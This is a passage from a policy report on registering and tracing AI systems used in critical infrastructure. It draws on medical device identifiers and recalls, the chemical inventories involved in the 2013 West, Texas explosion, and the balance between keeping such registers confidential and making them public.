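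The main advantage of leaving inventories with operators is that an operator can update its own list whenever it installs something, while a central copy starts going out of date the day it arrives. Bills of materials are also long, and an overseer would rarely need most of their contents. Keeping them separate avoids creating a single file that would show attackers where every weakness is. The response to Log4Shell supports this approach to some extent, because the organisations that coped best were those that knew their own systems.

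Overseers send queries during the emergency, when operators have little time to answer. Log4Shell became public just before a weekend in December. Security staff were working around the clock, and a regulator's request would have competed with repairs. Small utilities might have nobody able to run the search. An overseer who heard nothing from ten operators could not tell whether they were safe, overwhelmed or cut off. In the CrowdStrike outage, an inventory stored on an affected Windows server would also have been unavailable.

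The overseer must also know whom to ask. It could query every operator it supervises, but a product's users may include organisations outside the sector it oversees. For US federal agencies, the Board recommended only that CISA study the feasibility of a central inventory of all software, partly so that CISA could notify agencies of flaws effectively. Such an inventory is easier to build within one government than among thousands of private companies.

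The federal scanning system already combines the two approaches. Agencies search their own networks and regularly send results to the dashboard, and CISA can request a new search. For AI in infrastructure, a central register could sensibly hold a short entry for each system, listing its operator, product, provider, base model, service and emergency contact. These facts are few enough to update as they change, and an overseer could use them within minutes. Vendors and operators could keep the detailed bills of materials in a common format that allows automatic searches.

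Overseers should query vendors first where possible. In the example of 60 operators, the 24 that relied on the suspect model had bought their tools from three vendors. Asking those three vendors about a component would take much less work than asking 24 utilities, and small utilities would not need to understand their bills of materials. For in-house systems and open-weight models that operators run themselves, the overseer would still have to ask the operator.

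The arrangement would depend on fast replies, so overseers should rehearse it. A few times a year, an overseer could send a practice query, such as a request to find one named library, record how many vendors and operators answer within a day, and check some of the answers by inspection. Operators that fail repeatedly could send the overseer a full copy of their lists until they can answer reliably.

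## Medical device identifiers and recalls

Like the volunteers behind Log4j, who had no list of its users, makers of pacemakers and artificial hips may never learn which patient has which device, because they sell to hospitals and distributors. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that gives medical devices a code called a unique device identifier. The EU has a similar rule. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, suggest using these codes to follow medical AI products across countries and versions.

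### The identifier and the records around it

According to FDA's *UDI Basics*, manufacturers must normally print a device's identifier on its label and packaging and send information about the device to a public database. The identifier combines a code for the product model with details of the batch or individual unit. The US National Library of Medicine's tutorial *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* includes an example barcode. The last column of the table suggests equivalents for AI.

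| Part of the identifier | Example | Nearest equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Product model | 12345678901234 | The product, such as a control-room assistant |
| Expiry date | 2 January 2014 | The end of the vendor's support |
| Manufacturing date | 2 January 2010 | The release date |
| Batch | A1234 | A version that many customers received |
| Serial number | 1234 | One installation at one site |

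According to FDA's *Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID)*, the public database contains only the product part of the identifier, with flags for the other details on the label. The maker therefore doesn't need to add a new entry for every batch. Because the database doesn't record which hospital or patient has a device, a recall depends on other records that use the same code.

Suppose a hospital implants a pacemaker from batch A1234. A nurse scans the barcode, and the hospital's computer stores the identifier with the patient's name and the date. A year later the battery fails, and the hospital reports the failure with the identifier. The maker finds nine other reports about the same batch, checks its production records, and discovers that the faulty batteries also went into batch A1235. It recalls both batches. Each hospital then searches its records for the two batch numbers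 and calls in all its exposed patients, including those whose pacemakers still work.

The device identifier has to be on the label, in the failure reports, in the recall notice and in the patient's record. If the nurse doesn't scan the barcode, the hospital's search will miss that patient, even if everyone else does their job.

### What registries show that single reports do not

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain device failures to the FDA. These reports have long gone into the MAUDE database, although the FDA kept some summary reports from the public until 2019, as Medtech Insight's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* describes. MAUDE counts failures but does not record how many devices are in use.

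*An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, a study of adjustable rods for children with curved spines, found 1,016 reports, but the manufacturer did not provide the number of children who had the rods. The study took a published figure of 3,000 patients by May 2019 and guessed that another 3,000 had followed, which gives about one report for every six children. If the true total were 12,000, the rate would be half as high.

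An implant registry records every operation of a certain type, the product used, and any later operation to replace that product. Several countries have registries for artificial joints. They helped to expose problems with the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. In this type of implant, a metal ball moves inside a metal socket, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. *Patient perspectives on the need for implanted device information* lists metal-on-metal hips among high-profile implant recalls.

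Australia's joint registry reported in 2007 that patients with DePuy's ASR hip implant needed it replaced more often than expected. DePuy withdrew the product from Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, the registry for England and Wales had found that about 12% of patients with one version and 13% of those with the other needed the implant replaced within five years. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% in ten years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received the implant.

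Regulators had also received individual complaints, but some artificial hips of every kind fail early. Suppose a surgeon had implanted 20 ASR hips and replaced three of them within five years. Even if only 5% of ordinary implants fail in that time, a group of 20 would have three or more failures about once in 13 times, so the surgeon could reasonably put it down to bad luck. Among 1,000 patients, a 13% failure rate would mean about 130 replacements instead of 50, too many to attribute to chance.

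The registries were accurate but slow. Patients had to live with the implant for years before enough of them needed another operation for the problem to show in the data, and almost three years passed between the Australian warning and the worldwide recall.

### Where the chain breaks

*Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* (Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 19 people and 67 documents to study a large English hospital trust that had put barcodes on products, patients and places under a government programme. The trust had money, support from senior doctors and several years of practice, so its difficulties were probably not just due to inexperience.

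According to one interviewee, the trust scanned only about 5% of the products it bought. Staff saw scanning as time-consuming, so the trust prioritized items that were expensive, irreplaceable or a safety concern. Most everyday items, such as syringes, arrived without suitable barcodes. Some suppliers also delivered straight to the wards, bypassing the hospital's normal purchasing process.

Staff usually scanned implants, but not always. Some scanned them after the operation instead of before, which could mean missing a safety alert. Training helped, but staff tended to return to old habits after a few months. Suppliers sometimes changed a product's code unexpectedly, so the trust added historical data to its inventory to link the old and new codes.

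Lichtner and colleagues warn that a nearly complete record can create a new risk, because people may assume it is complete. If a hospital scans 90% of its implants and 200 patients received a faulty one, a search will find about 180 patients, and staff may not realize that about 20 are missing. A hospital that knew its records were poor would probably check the operating notes as well.

The identifier may also be recorded only in the hospital's stock system. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* reported in 2021 that the identifier had had limited effect in the United States because neither patients' electronic records nor insurance claims contained it. Certified record systems had to be able to store the identifier, but hospitals did not have to use that feature. *The European Medical Device Regulation* explains that EU hospitals, by contrast, must record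 the identifiers of certain high-risk implants.

Insurance claims are a poor substitute for device identifiers. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system*, a 2026 review, cites a South Korean study in which only 32.62% of 42,171 claim codes had registered identifiers, with an average of 53 identifiers per code. An insurer could therefore tell that a patient had received a certain type of device, but often not which one. An AI register that recorded only "predictive maintenance" or "language-model assistant" would have the same weakness.

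Devices that people use at home are even harder to trace. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of sleep apnoea machines because foam inside them could break down and release toxic particles, according to Legal Examiner's *Why the FDA Rarely Forces Medical Device Recalls*. ProPublica reported that the company had received thousands of complaints before the recall without passing them on to the FDA. Many patients had obtained their machines from equipment suppliers, so Philips had no complete list of users and asked owners to register their machines on a website. In March 2022, almost nine months after the recall, the FDA judged the company's efforts to notify people inadequate and ordered it to do more.

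Every machine had a serial number, so identifying a faulty one was easy once its owner came forward, but finding the owners was hard. The comparable case in AI is a utility that bought a tool through a contractor and never registered with the vendor.

The FDA mostly relies on manufacturers to carry out recalls. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, all of them voluntary, and lacked the staff to close recalls within its three-month target. The FDA closes a recall when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device, so it can do so without confirming that every user has heard about the recall.

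### What the FDA's list of AI devices records

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices, one of the longest-running public lists of AI products. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, each entry gives the date of the FDA's decision, the submission number, the device and company names, the medical panel that led the review, and a product code for the type of device.

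The entries do not include the software version or the base model. In a July 2025 copy of the page, the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models, which include large language models. The Medical Futurist found that no device on the list used generative AI or a large language model by September 2026, so the lack of a base-model field has probably done little harm so far.

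The missing software version is already a problem. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices, which found that 44.9% had received software updates and that the records did not fully connect those updates to later failures. Some FDA clearances now include a plan for future changes that lets the maker retrain the software without a new application. The submission number can therefore stay the same while the product's behaviour changes.

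The FDA also warns that its list is not comprehensive. Staff identify AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, so the list may omit a product whose maker describes it in other terms. Ong and colleagues read the documents behind some entries and doubted that the products belonged on the list.

Ong and colleagues also reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI, and Britain's did not publish device names. Regulators typically kept approvals, failure reports and recalls in separate databases with different search tools and terms. A product or manufacturer could have different names in different countries.

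### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Because the records lack a dependable common identifier, researchers have to match them by other means. Their totals vary.

| Study | AI devices examined | Failure reports found | Recalls found | How researchers matched reports to devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | Not studied | FDA clearance files and a commercial database |
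| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489, on 36 devices | 113, on 40 devices | FDA submission numbers |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Reports on 52 devices | 43 devices | Names of makers and devices |

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covered reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) started with devices cleared up to July 2023 and searched for reports in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used data up to August 2024. The different dates and device lists explain some of the variation, but the matching methods probably matter too. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes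 another study, which linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls.

Failure reports gave little warning of recalls. In the data from Lin and colleagues, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no failure report. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, but 22 of their 43 recalled devices had neither a report nor a notice. The makers may have found these faults themselves, which would be good news, or reports may have existed under names that the search did not match. Without a shared identifier, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

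A search of the European notices by maker and device name returned 909 matches, but only 686 concerned the device itself, and 179 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Only 16 devices appeared in both the American reports and the European notices, while 61 appeared in just one. An overseer who searched only one source would have missed many of the devices with known problems.

Lin and colleagues found that 85 of the 113 recalls involved software. In some, the software flipped images or brought up a different patient's scan. Ren and colleagues found that 12 of the 31 devices with problems in how people used them had been recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that usage problems more than tripled the risk of recall, but the numbers were so small that the estimate was barely distinguishable from no effect. Nine of the 18 devices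 with reports marked "insufficient information" had been recalled.

The reports themselves lack a lot of information, and Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices lacked more than reports on medical devices in general.

| Detail of the event | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
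| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% figure may be too high, because Babic and colleagues' counts for that field add up to 65%. Both figures are well above the rate for other devices. Makers sometimes tried to fill the gaps but could not reach the user, or the user refused to help.

The missing dates would hinder tracing the most, because an overseer needs them to look up the version. In the invented case, four of the 60 operators reported faults. If each report had a 32% chance of lacking a date, all four would have dates only about 21% of the time.

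Completed fields could also mislead. Reporters classed two events as deaths, but in both, the family or the later account indicated that the device was not responsible. Another report, classed as an injury, described a heart scan that wrongly came back negative for a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues would like independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would improve the classification but delay the first warning, so an overseer might do better to accept a quick report and correct it later.

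The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Some of the glucose reports described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues note that the two makers may be more diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

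Software may also fail without anyone filing a report under a software category. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports under software product codes among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. That count excludes software inside physical equipment and faults that users didn't recognise or worked around instead of reporting. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who ignore an unhelpful triage tool without reporting it. Control room operators could do the same with a bad forecasting tool, and the overseer would not learn of the problem.

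Some faults show up only across many cases. A device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease may be working properly even if the patient turns out to be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that makers report every three months on significant changes to training data and conditions of use, and check their products' performance across groups of patients. This would also help catch the silent degradation Shelby describes, for example in a tool that predicts equipment failures. A utility would have to keep the tool's predictions and compare them with what happened.

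In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for reports of harmful events, intended to replace seven databases. Device reports were due to move there by the end of May, but had not yet arrived when Emergo by UL, a consultancy, described the platform around the middle of the year. The FDA's announcement does not cover recalls or the product catalogue. A single search page would save time, but a report without a product identifier would still be hard to match to other records.

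### The EU device database in 2026

The EU passed its current medical device law in 2017 and planned a central database, EUDAMED, to support it, but the first modules became compulsory only in 2026. According to TÜV NORD's *EUDAMED mandatory use of first four modules from May 28 2026*, the European Commission confirmed in November 2025 that four modules were fully functional, which started a six-month countdown. Since 28 May 2026, companies have had to register themselves and their devices, the bodies that check devices have had to enter certificates, and national authorities have had to use the market surveillance module.

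Older devices had more time. *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from the Irish regulator HPRA, gives a deadline of 28 November 2026 for devices already on the market and 28 May 2027 for older certificates. The catalogue of products should therefore be nearly complete by now, provided companies met the November deadline. The EU AI Act has no similar deadline for most older AI systems, which can stay unregistered until their design changes significantly.

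The module for incident reports is behind the others. *EUDAMED mandatory use*, by the device certifier DNV, said the Commission expected it in the third quarter of 2026. If the same six-month countdown applies, reporting through it could not become compulsory before 2027. Until then, national authorities keep their own incident records. If hospitals in Portugal and Poland reported the same fault in the same product, an official would have to search both countries' records to notice.

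The EU's arrangements for medical devices are more useful for tracing than its plans for AI in critical infrastructure. A device has one product code throughout the EU, and its manufacturer registers it in one database. The AI Act requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered nationally and sets no common code for them.

### Putting the identifier where people need it

Even if an AI register assigns every product a code, in an emergency an overseer also needs that code in the incident report, to know which product failed, and in each deployer's entry, to find the others who use it. If either lacks the code, the overseer has to match names, as researchers did when studying AI medical devices.

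Unlike an implant, software can report its own identity. Under the US rule, medical software distributed without packaging can show its identifier on the start-up screen or in a menu, with the version number in the part of the identifier that describes the batch. An AI tool in a control room could likewise write its product code and version into every log entry and fill them in automatically on an incident form, so nobody would have to remember to scan anything.

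A tool that relies on a hosted base model should also log which model version answered each request. The vendor would need to get this information from the model's developer. If the developer doesn't provide it, investigators can later ask the developer which version was running at the time of the request.

Incident forms could reduce the remaining errors by letting operators choose from their own register entries instead of typing a product name. A compulsory free-text field might only produce meaningless entries like those in some banks' registers. The form would also need an option for unlisted systems, since operators will sometimes discover an unregistered tool only when it fails. The overseer could then add the tool to the register and ask the vendor who else has it.

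Vendors will also merge, rename products and change their codes, as the hospital's suppliers did. The register should keep the old code and link it to the new one. Otherwise, the search will miss operators that bought a product under its former name.

Overseers can test this before an accident by sampling incident reports and counting how many contain a code that matches a register entry. If only half do, they know they will also have to make phone calls in the next emergency.

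## Chemical inventories and the West, Texas explosion

When a medical device fails, the overseer mainly needs to find other people who have the same device. Chemical inventories also serve people with much less time, such as a fire crew that needs to know what is inside a burning building. The United States and the EU have run these inventories for decades. The explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, on 17 April 2013 is a well-documented example of how they can fail. The official investigation is *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), by the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

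### What the lists record

An American site that stores hazardous chemicals may have to file with several authorities. Under a 1986 law, it sends a yearly inventory form to a state commission, a local planning committee and the local fire department. Some sites must also send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan, which describes possible accidents, how the site prevents them and how staff would respond. From 2007 to 2023, sites with large enough amounts of any of 322 chemicals also had to report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ranked them by how much harm terrorists could do there. In the EU, operators notify a national authority under the Seveso rules, named after the Italian town where a toxic release occurred in 1976.

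| List | Who receives it | What a site reports | When ammonium nitrate fertiliser counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly US inventory form | State commission, local planning committee, fire department | Each chemical's name, largest and average amounts, storage method and location | From 5 tons, with exemptions for farms and some retailers |
| US risk management plan | EPA | Possible accidents, prevention, emergency response | Never, because it is not on EPA's list |
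| US anti-terrorism filing (until 2023) | DHS | Chemicals, amounts, location, industry | From 1 ton, in transport packaging only |
| EU Seveso notification | National authority | Substances, amounts, physical form, activity, surroundings | From 1,250 tonnes |

Seveso operators must describe nearby sites that could cause an accident or make one worse. Because each operator knows only its own stock, the national authority identifies sites where an accident at one could trigger an accident at another, which safety engineers call the domino effect. The operators of those sites must exchange information and account for the danger in their emergency plans. An AI register could similarly help an authority identify systems that could affect each other because they exchange data. If one grid operator's AI forecast feeds another operator's scheduling tool, an error in the forecast could spread to the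 tool even if the two share no model or supplier.

The main fields in a chemical inventory have rough equivalents for AI.

| Chemical field | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Product, base model and version | A provider can change a hosted model overnight |
| Quantity | What the tool can control, and how many people the service supplies | There is no common unit, and one tool that opens valves may matter more than 50 that draft emails |
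| Location | Deployer's site, service supported, and host | The three may be in different countries |
| Threshold | A legal category, such as "safety component" | It can depend on the maker's stated purpose, which nobody can weigh |

The inventory form also briefly describes how a chemical is stored. Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, but it feeds a fire and can explode if it becomes hot and contaminated. The company in West kept it in wooden bins inside a wooden building, and the CSB concluded that the wood helped the fire grow and probably contributed to the explosion. For an AI tool, the nearest equivalent to the storage method is whether an operator has to approve its actions.

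### The fire

Dispatchers sent the town's volunteer fire department to the site at about 7:29 pm, and the explosion came at about 7:51. In those 22 minutes nobody formally took command, ordered a general evacuation or activated the county's alert system. Many residents watched the fire from their homes, their cars or the street. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to help with the emergency, and injured more than 260. About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Safety* (2014).

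### What the fire crew had and used

The CSB found that the company had already reported the quantity and location of its hazardous chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, to the fire department. Its forms for 2000 to 2012 all listed ammonia, a toxic gas that it stored as a liquid, but only the 2012 form listed ammonium nitrate. That form was due by 1 March 2013, so the department had probably held it for a few months at most. Some of the firefighters knew about the fertiliser anyway, and one of those who died worked for the company.

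According to GAO, the facility's form for 2012 listed 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, while the CSB estimates that 40 to 60 tons were on site at the time of the explosion. Both figures may be right, because the form records the largest amount present at any time during the year it covers. For a fire crew, an overestimate is a fairly safe mistake. No mistake about versions in an AI register is similarly safe, since an overseer who relies on last year's version may warn the wrong operators.

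The crew worried about the ammonia instead. The department had drilled at the site for an ammonia leak but not for a fertiliser fire. An off-duty fire captain from Dallas advised the volunteers that they lacked the resources to fight the growing fire and should cool the ammonia tanks. The fertiliser exploded before they got water onto the tanks.

The CSB links this focus on ammonia to the risk management plan, which covered only that chemical. The company's staff and the emergency responders knew more about the dangers of ammonia than about those of ammonium nitrate. The responders may never have seen the plan, since the CSB found no evidence that the company had shared it with the fire department or the county. Even so, the legal duty to plan for ammonia seems to have shaped what people prepared for. Similarly, an AI register that covered only protection systems could draw attention away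 from a maintenance assistant that can change the same settings.

Investigators found copies of a standard emergency guidebook in the glove boxes of damaged fire vehicles. There is no evidence of whether anyone opened one, and no record that anyone consulted the manufacturers' safety sheets. These documents might not have given firefighters clear guidance. One manufacturer's sheet advised flooding the fire with water but didn't mention distance or evacuation. Another advised flooding it from a distance and withdrawing from a "massive" fire, without specifying the distance or defining "massive". The state's 349-page training manual on hazardous materials mentioned ammonium nitrate twice and did not cover the danger of an explosion.

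A more complete inventory would therefore probably have changed little that night. The crew needed a clear instruction alongside the chemical's name and amount, such as the one the first manufacturer published after the accident. The manufacturer advised crews not to fight a fire that has engulfed the building and to evacuate everyone within half a mile.

An entry in an AI register could link to similar instructions on how to disconnect the tool, which settings to check afterwards, and when switching it off would be more dangerous than leaving it on. The deployer would have to write them, because the provider may not know how a particular utility has connected the product. Operators and overseers would have to practise using them. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* describes a recommendation that West's fire department write procedures for planning ahead at sites with hazardous materials.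 The CSB appears to have closed it without an acceptable response.

### Thresholds and exemptions

The county's emergency plan should have included the company but did not. According to the CSB, the county's planning committee thought the company was exempt and said that the state had confirmed this. The inventory law exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, but not chemicals that a retailer blends to make fertiliser, as this company did. The exemption also does not affect the separate duty to plan for ammonia, and the company had 17 tons of it against a threshold of a quarter of a ton. EPA had answered some hypothetical questions about the exemption but had published little general guidance.

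A retail exemption also freed the company from federal workplace rules on ammonia. Those rules would have required it to study the layout of its site, which the CSB thinks would probably have drawn attention to how close the ammonia tanks were to the fertiliser. The explosion damaged the tanks, and a stronger blast could have released the gas into the town.

It is less clear whether the company had to make the anti-terrorism filing. The CSB says it did, because it held up to 60 tons of fertiliser and the threshold was one ton. DHS officials told GAO that they weren't certain, since the threshold counted only fertiliser in transport packaging, such as bulk bags, and the department had not visited the site after the explosion. The packaging rule makes sense for a list meant to prevent theft, but fertiliser stored loose in a wooden bin can still explode.

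With 270 tons, the site would also have fallen below the EU's threshold of 1,250 tonnes, though individual European countries may set stricter rules. Canadian officials told GAO that sites with 22 tons or more must complete a risk assessment and an emergency plan, so a site like West would have needed both.

Authorities set these thresholds for different purposes, and a site could fall outside several of them and still endanger a town. The EU's rules on AI similarly leave out tools that are not safety components. If a central AI register had a short entry for every system that a utility uses in its operations, overseers could limit their requests for more detail to systems that could disrupt the service.

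### Lists that nobody had compared

After the explosion, members of Congress asked GAO how many American sites had ammonium nitrate. GAO found that the total was unknown. The DHS list had 1,345 sites in 47 states in August 2013, but it omitted sites that were exempt, held less than the threshold amount or had failed to file.

To see how much was missing, GAO asked four states that use a lot of the fertiliser for their own records. Texas and Alabama supplied them. In Texas, GAO also used a list of companies registered with the state chemist to produce, store or sell ammonium nitrate.

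| Sites with ammonium nitrate | Texas | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one list | 189 | 91 |
| On the state's inventory list | 127 | 57 |
| On the DHS list | 52 | 71 |
| On the state chemist's list | 77 | Not used |
| On every list used | 17 | 37 |

The DHS list therefore lacked 72% of the known sites in Texas and 22% in Alabama. Yen (2014), in the Associated Press story *Federal investigation reveals little oversight of U.S. chemical plants*, wrote that spot checks showed the federal list missed up to two-thirds of sites, which is roughly right for Texas but far too high for Alabama. Many of the missing sites may not have been required to file with DHS, but GAO lacked the data to tell.

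The state lists were incomplete too. The Texas inventory was missing 62 of the 189 sites, and the Alabama inventory was missing 34 of the 91.

Sites on none of the lists are harder to count, but the overlap between lists gives a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In Alabama, the DHS list included 37 of the 57 sites on the state's list, or 65%. If it also included 65% of all sites, its 71 entries would imply a total of about 109, which is 18 more than the two lists contain together. The same calculation for pairs of Texas lists gives totals of 222 to 287.

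These estimates assume that being on one list doesn't affect a site's chance of being on another. Exemptions break this assumption and tend to make the estimates too high, because some sites could never appear on both lists. Companies that ignore every reporting duty tend to make them too low. An overseer of AI systems could get better estimates by comparing operators' entries with vendors' customer lists, provided that both used the same definition of a reportable system. Vendors' lists would also be a check on operators who forget to report or choose not to. In West, the two manufacturers that supplied the fertiliser presumably had records of their deliveries, but the DHS programme relied on each site to report itself.

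Comparing lists also produces false alarms. After the explosion, DHS obtained the Texas data, compared it with its own list, and sent letters to 106 sites that might have broken the rules. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria for reporting. DHS officials also told GAO that a company might file with different agencies under different names and addresses, or draw the boundary of its site differently. Common identifiers would remove some of these mismatches, but even without them, sending a letter to check takes little effort.

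DHS did not share its list with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), although DHS officials knew of nothing that prohibited it, so the law doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to comparing the federal lists. OSHA told GAO that it would have difficulty targeting inspections at sites with ammonium nitrate because it lacked such data. The state inventories did not routinely reach federal agencies either.

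A partial solution already existed in E-Plan, a University of Texas at Dallas database that held 2012 inventory forms from more than half the states and gave many local emergency crews quick access to them. Federal agencies made little use of it. DHS officials said it was incomplete, and some participating states did not let federal agencies see their data. Nobody was responsible for reconciling the lists. For AI, the law could require one overseer to compare the registers every few months and follow up on the differences.

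### Changes since 2013

In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve how they share information about chemical sites. DHS and EPA began comparing their lists of sites, and EPA wrote to those that appeared to lack a risk management plan. The comparison could not identify sites whose only hazard was ammonium nitrate, because EPA's list of regulated chemicals did not include it. In 2016 the CSB recommended adding it, but EPA revised its risk management rule in 2024 without doing so.

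Texas moved its inventory programme from the health department to the environmental agency. The state fire marshal's office also showed counties software that estimates how far an explosion at a fertiliser site would reach. That estimate shows which area to evacuate, so it is much closer to what the crew in West needed than an inventory entry alone. In October 2015, 48% of the 40 sites in Texas that stored ammonium nitrate fertiliser were within half a mile of a school, nursing home or hospital.

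The anti-terrorism programme ended in July 2023, when its legal authority expired and CISA, the part of DHS that ran it, could no longer enforce its rules. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, and the industry was worried about losing it. According to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of the renewal bill before the Senate left for its summer break. That November, Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, pointed out in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme for chemical security.

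The programme does not seem to have resumed. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, recommends that DHS offer companies voluntary ways to check their staff for terrorist ties. It also estimates that 89 million people lived or worked near a site with high-risk chemicals in 2025.

The lapse has probably left the federal government without a current national list of sites that store ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The old filings describe sites as they were in mid-2023 at the latest, and hackers broke into the system that holds them in January 2024. Fire departments still receive yearly inventory forms, which a separate law requires. An AI register would be safer from a similar lapse if its legal authority had no expiry date, or if operators had a separate duty to keep their own entries current and give them to an overseer on request.

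## Confidentiality against usefulness

The January 2024 break-in at the US chemical security database exposed information much like what an AI register would hold, so lawmakers have to decide who may read such a register. This is difficult because attackers would want many of the same fields as overseers. An overseer could use a list of utilities that have not rehearsed a fallback to decide whom to call first in an outage, but an attacker could use it to choose targets.

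### The case for secrecy

Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined. A vendor may advertise that a utility uses its product, and a model developer may name that vendor as a customer. Someone who combined such facts across a whole sector could find that many operators depend on one base model, as 24 of 60 do in the invented case. An attacker could then concentrate on corrupting that model.

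How much a register would help attackers depends on what they can already find out. The people who exploited Log4j did not need one, because they could scan the internet for vulnerable computers. Such a scan should not find an internal control-room tool, so a register listing the tool's users would help attackers more. Attackers could also map much of the AI industry from public documents, as Cen and colleagues did, but they would miss most private contracts.

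Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A vendor's competitors would like to see its customer list, and its choice of base model may reveal its costs. These are good reasons not to publish the entries, but they don't justify withholding them from an overseer, which doesn't compete with the vendor.

Companies may also write down less if outsiders will read it. A 2024 EPA rule requires many chemical sites to explain, in the risk management plans they file, why they rejected certain safety recommendations from their own hazard reviews. In February 2026 the agency proposed dropping this requirement. It wrote that review teams might stop recording some ideas as "recommendations" so that the company would not have to justify rejecting them (Federal Register, 2026), but it gave no examples.

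The argument for confidentiality is strongest for opinions and near misses, since an inspector can rarely prove that an engineer left a worry out of the minutes. Product names and version numbers are easier to check, because an inspector can compare the register entry with the software in the control room. Publicity would therefore probably harm the honesty of registers less than that of incident reports.

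### The case for openness

Outsiders sometimes find mistakes an authority has missed. In 2021 a commenter on the chemical accident rules showed that companies had filed 6.7% of their accident reports late, and the EPA cited this analysis when it proposed stricter rules in 2022. AI Analytics could count the blanks in the US inventory of federal AI only because the government had published the file.

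People who live or work near a hazard also have a use for the data. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, make this case for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that campaigns for public access to environmental information. They cite the EPA's figure of 81 accidents at 11,510 registered chemical sites in 2023. A study the agency cites found no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. Accidents are far more common than attacks, but security measures, including limits on the data, may be part of the reason attacks are rare.

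Public disclosure is less useful for AI systems than for chemical sites. A family living beside a chemical site can learn the evacuation route, but it can't do much with the name of the base model in its water company's scheduling tool. Other operators could use that information. For example, two neighbouring grid operators that rely on the same model would know not to count on each other's tools if it failed.

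Secrecy can also protect the authority that holds the data. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which let manufacturers report many device failures confidentially for almost 20 years.

### Device reports that surgeons could not see

KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* traces the practice to around 2000, when about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. The FDA let some manufacturers send it periodic spreadsheets instead of filing each event in MAUDE, the public database, to save work and make sudden increases easier to spot. At first the agency published a list of the exempt devices, but by the time of the article it would not provide a complete one.

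The exempt devices included surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. In 2016 the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who relied on MAUDE would have seen fewer than 1% of the reports the FDA received that year.

Douglas Kwazneski was helping with an operation when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE and found nothing, but when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, told reporters he had never heard of the reporting programme.

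A separate exemption let makers of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, file a single public report with a spreadsheet of injuries attached. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 patients. Anyone counting public reports would have counted these as one injury, and a request for the spreadsheet could take up to two years.

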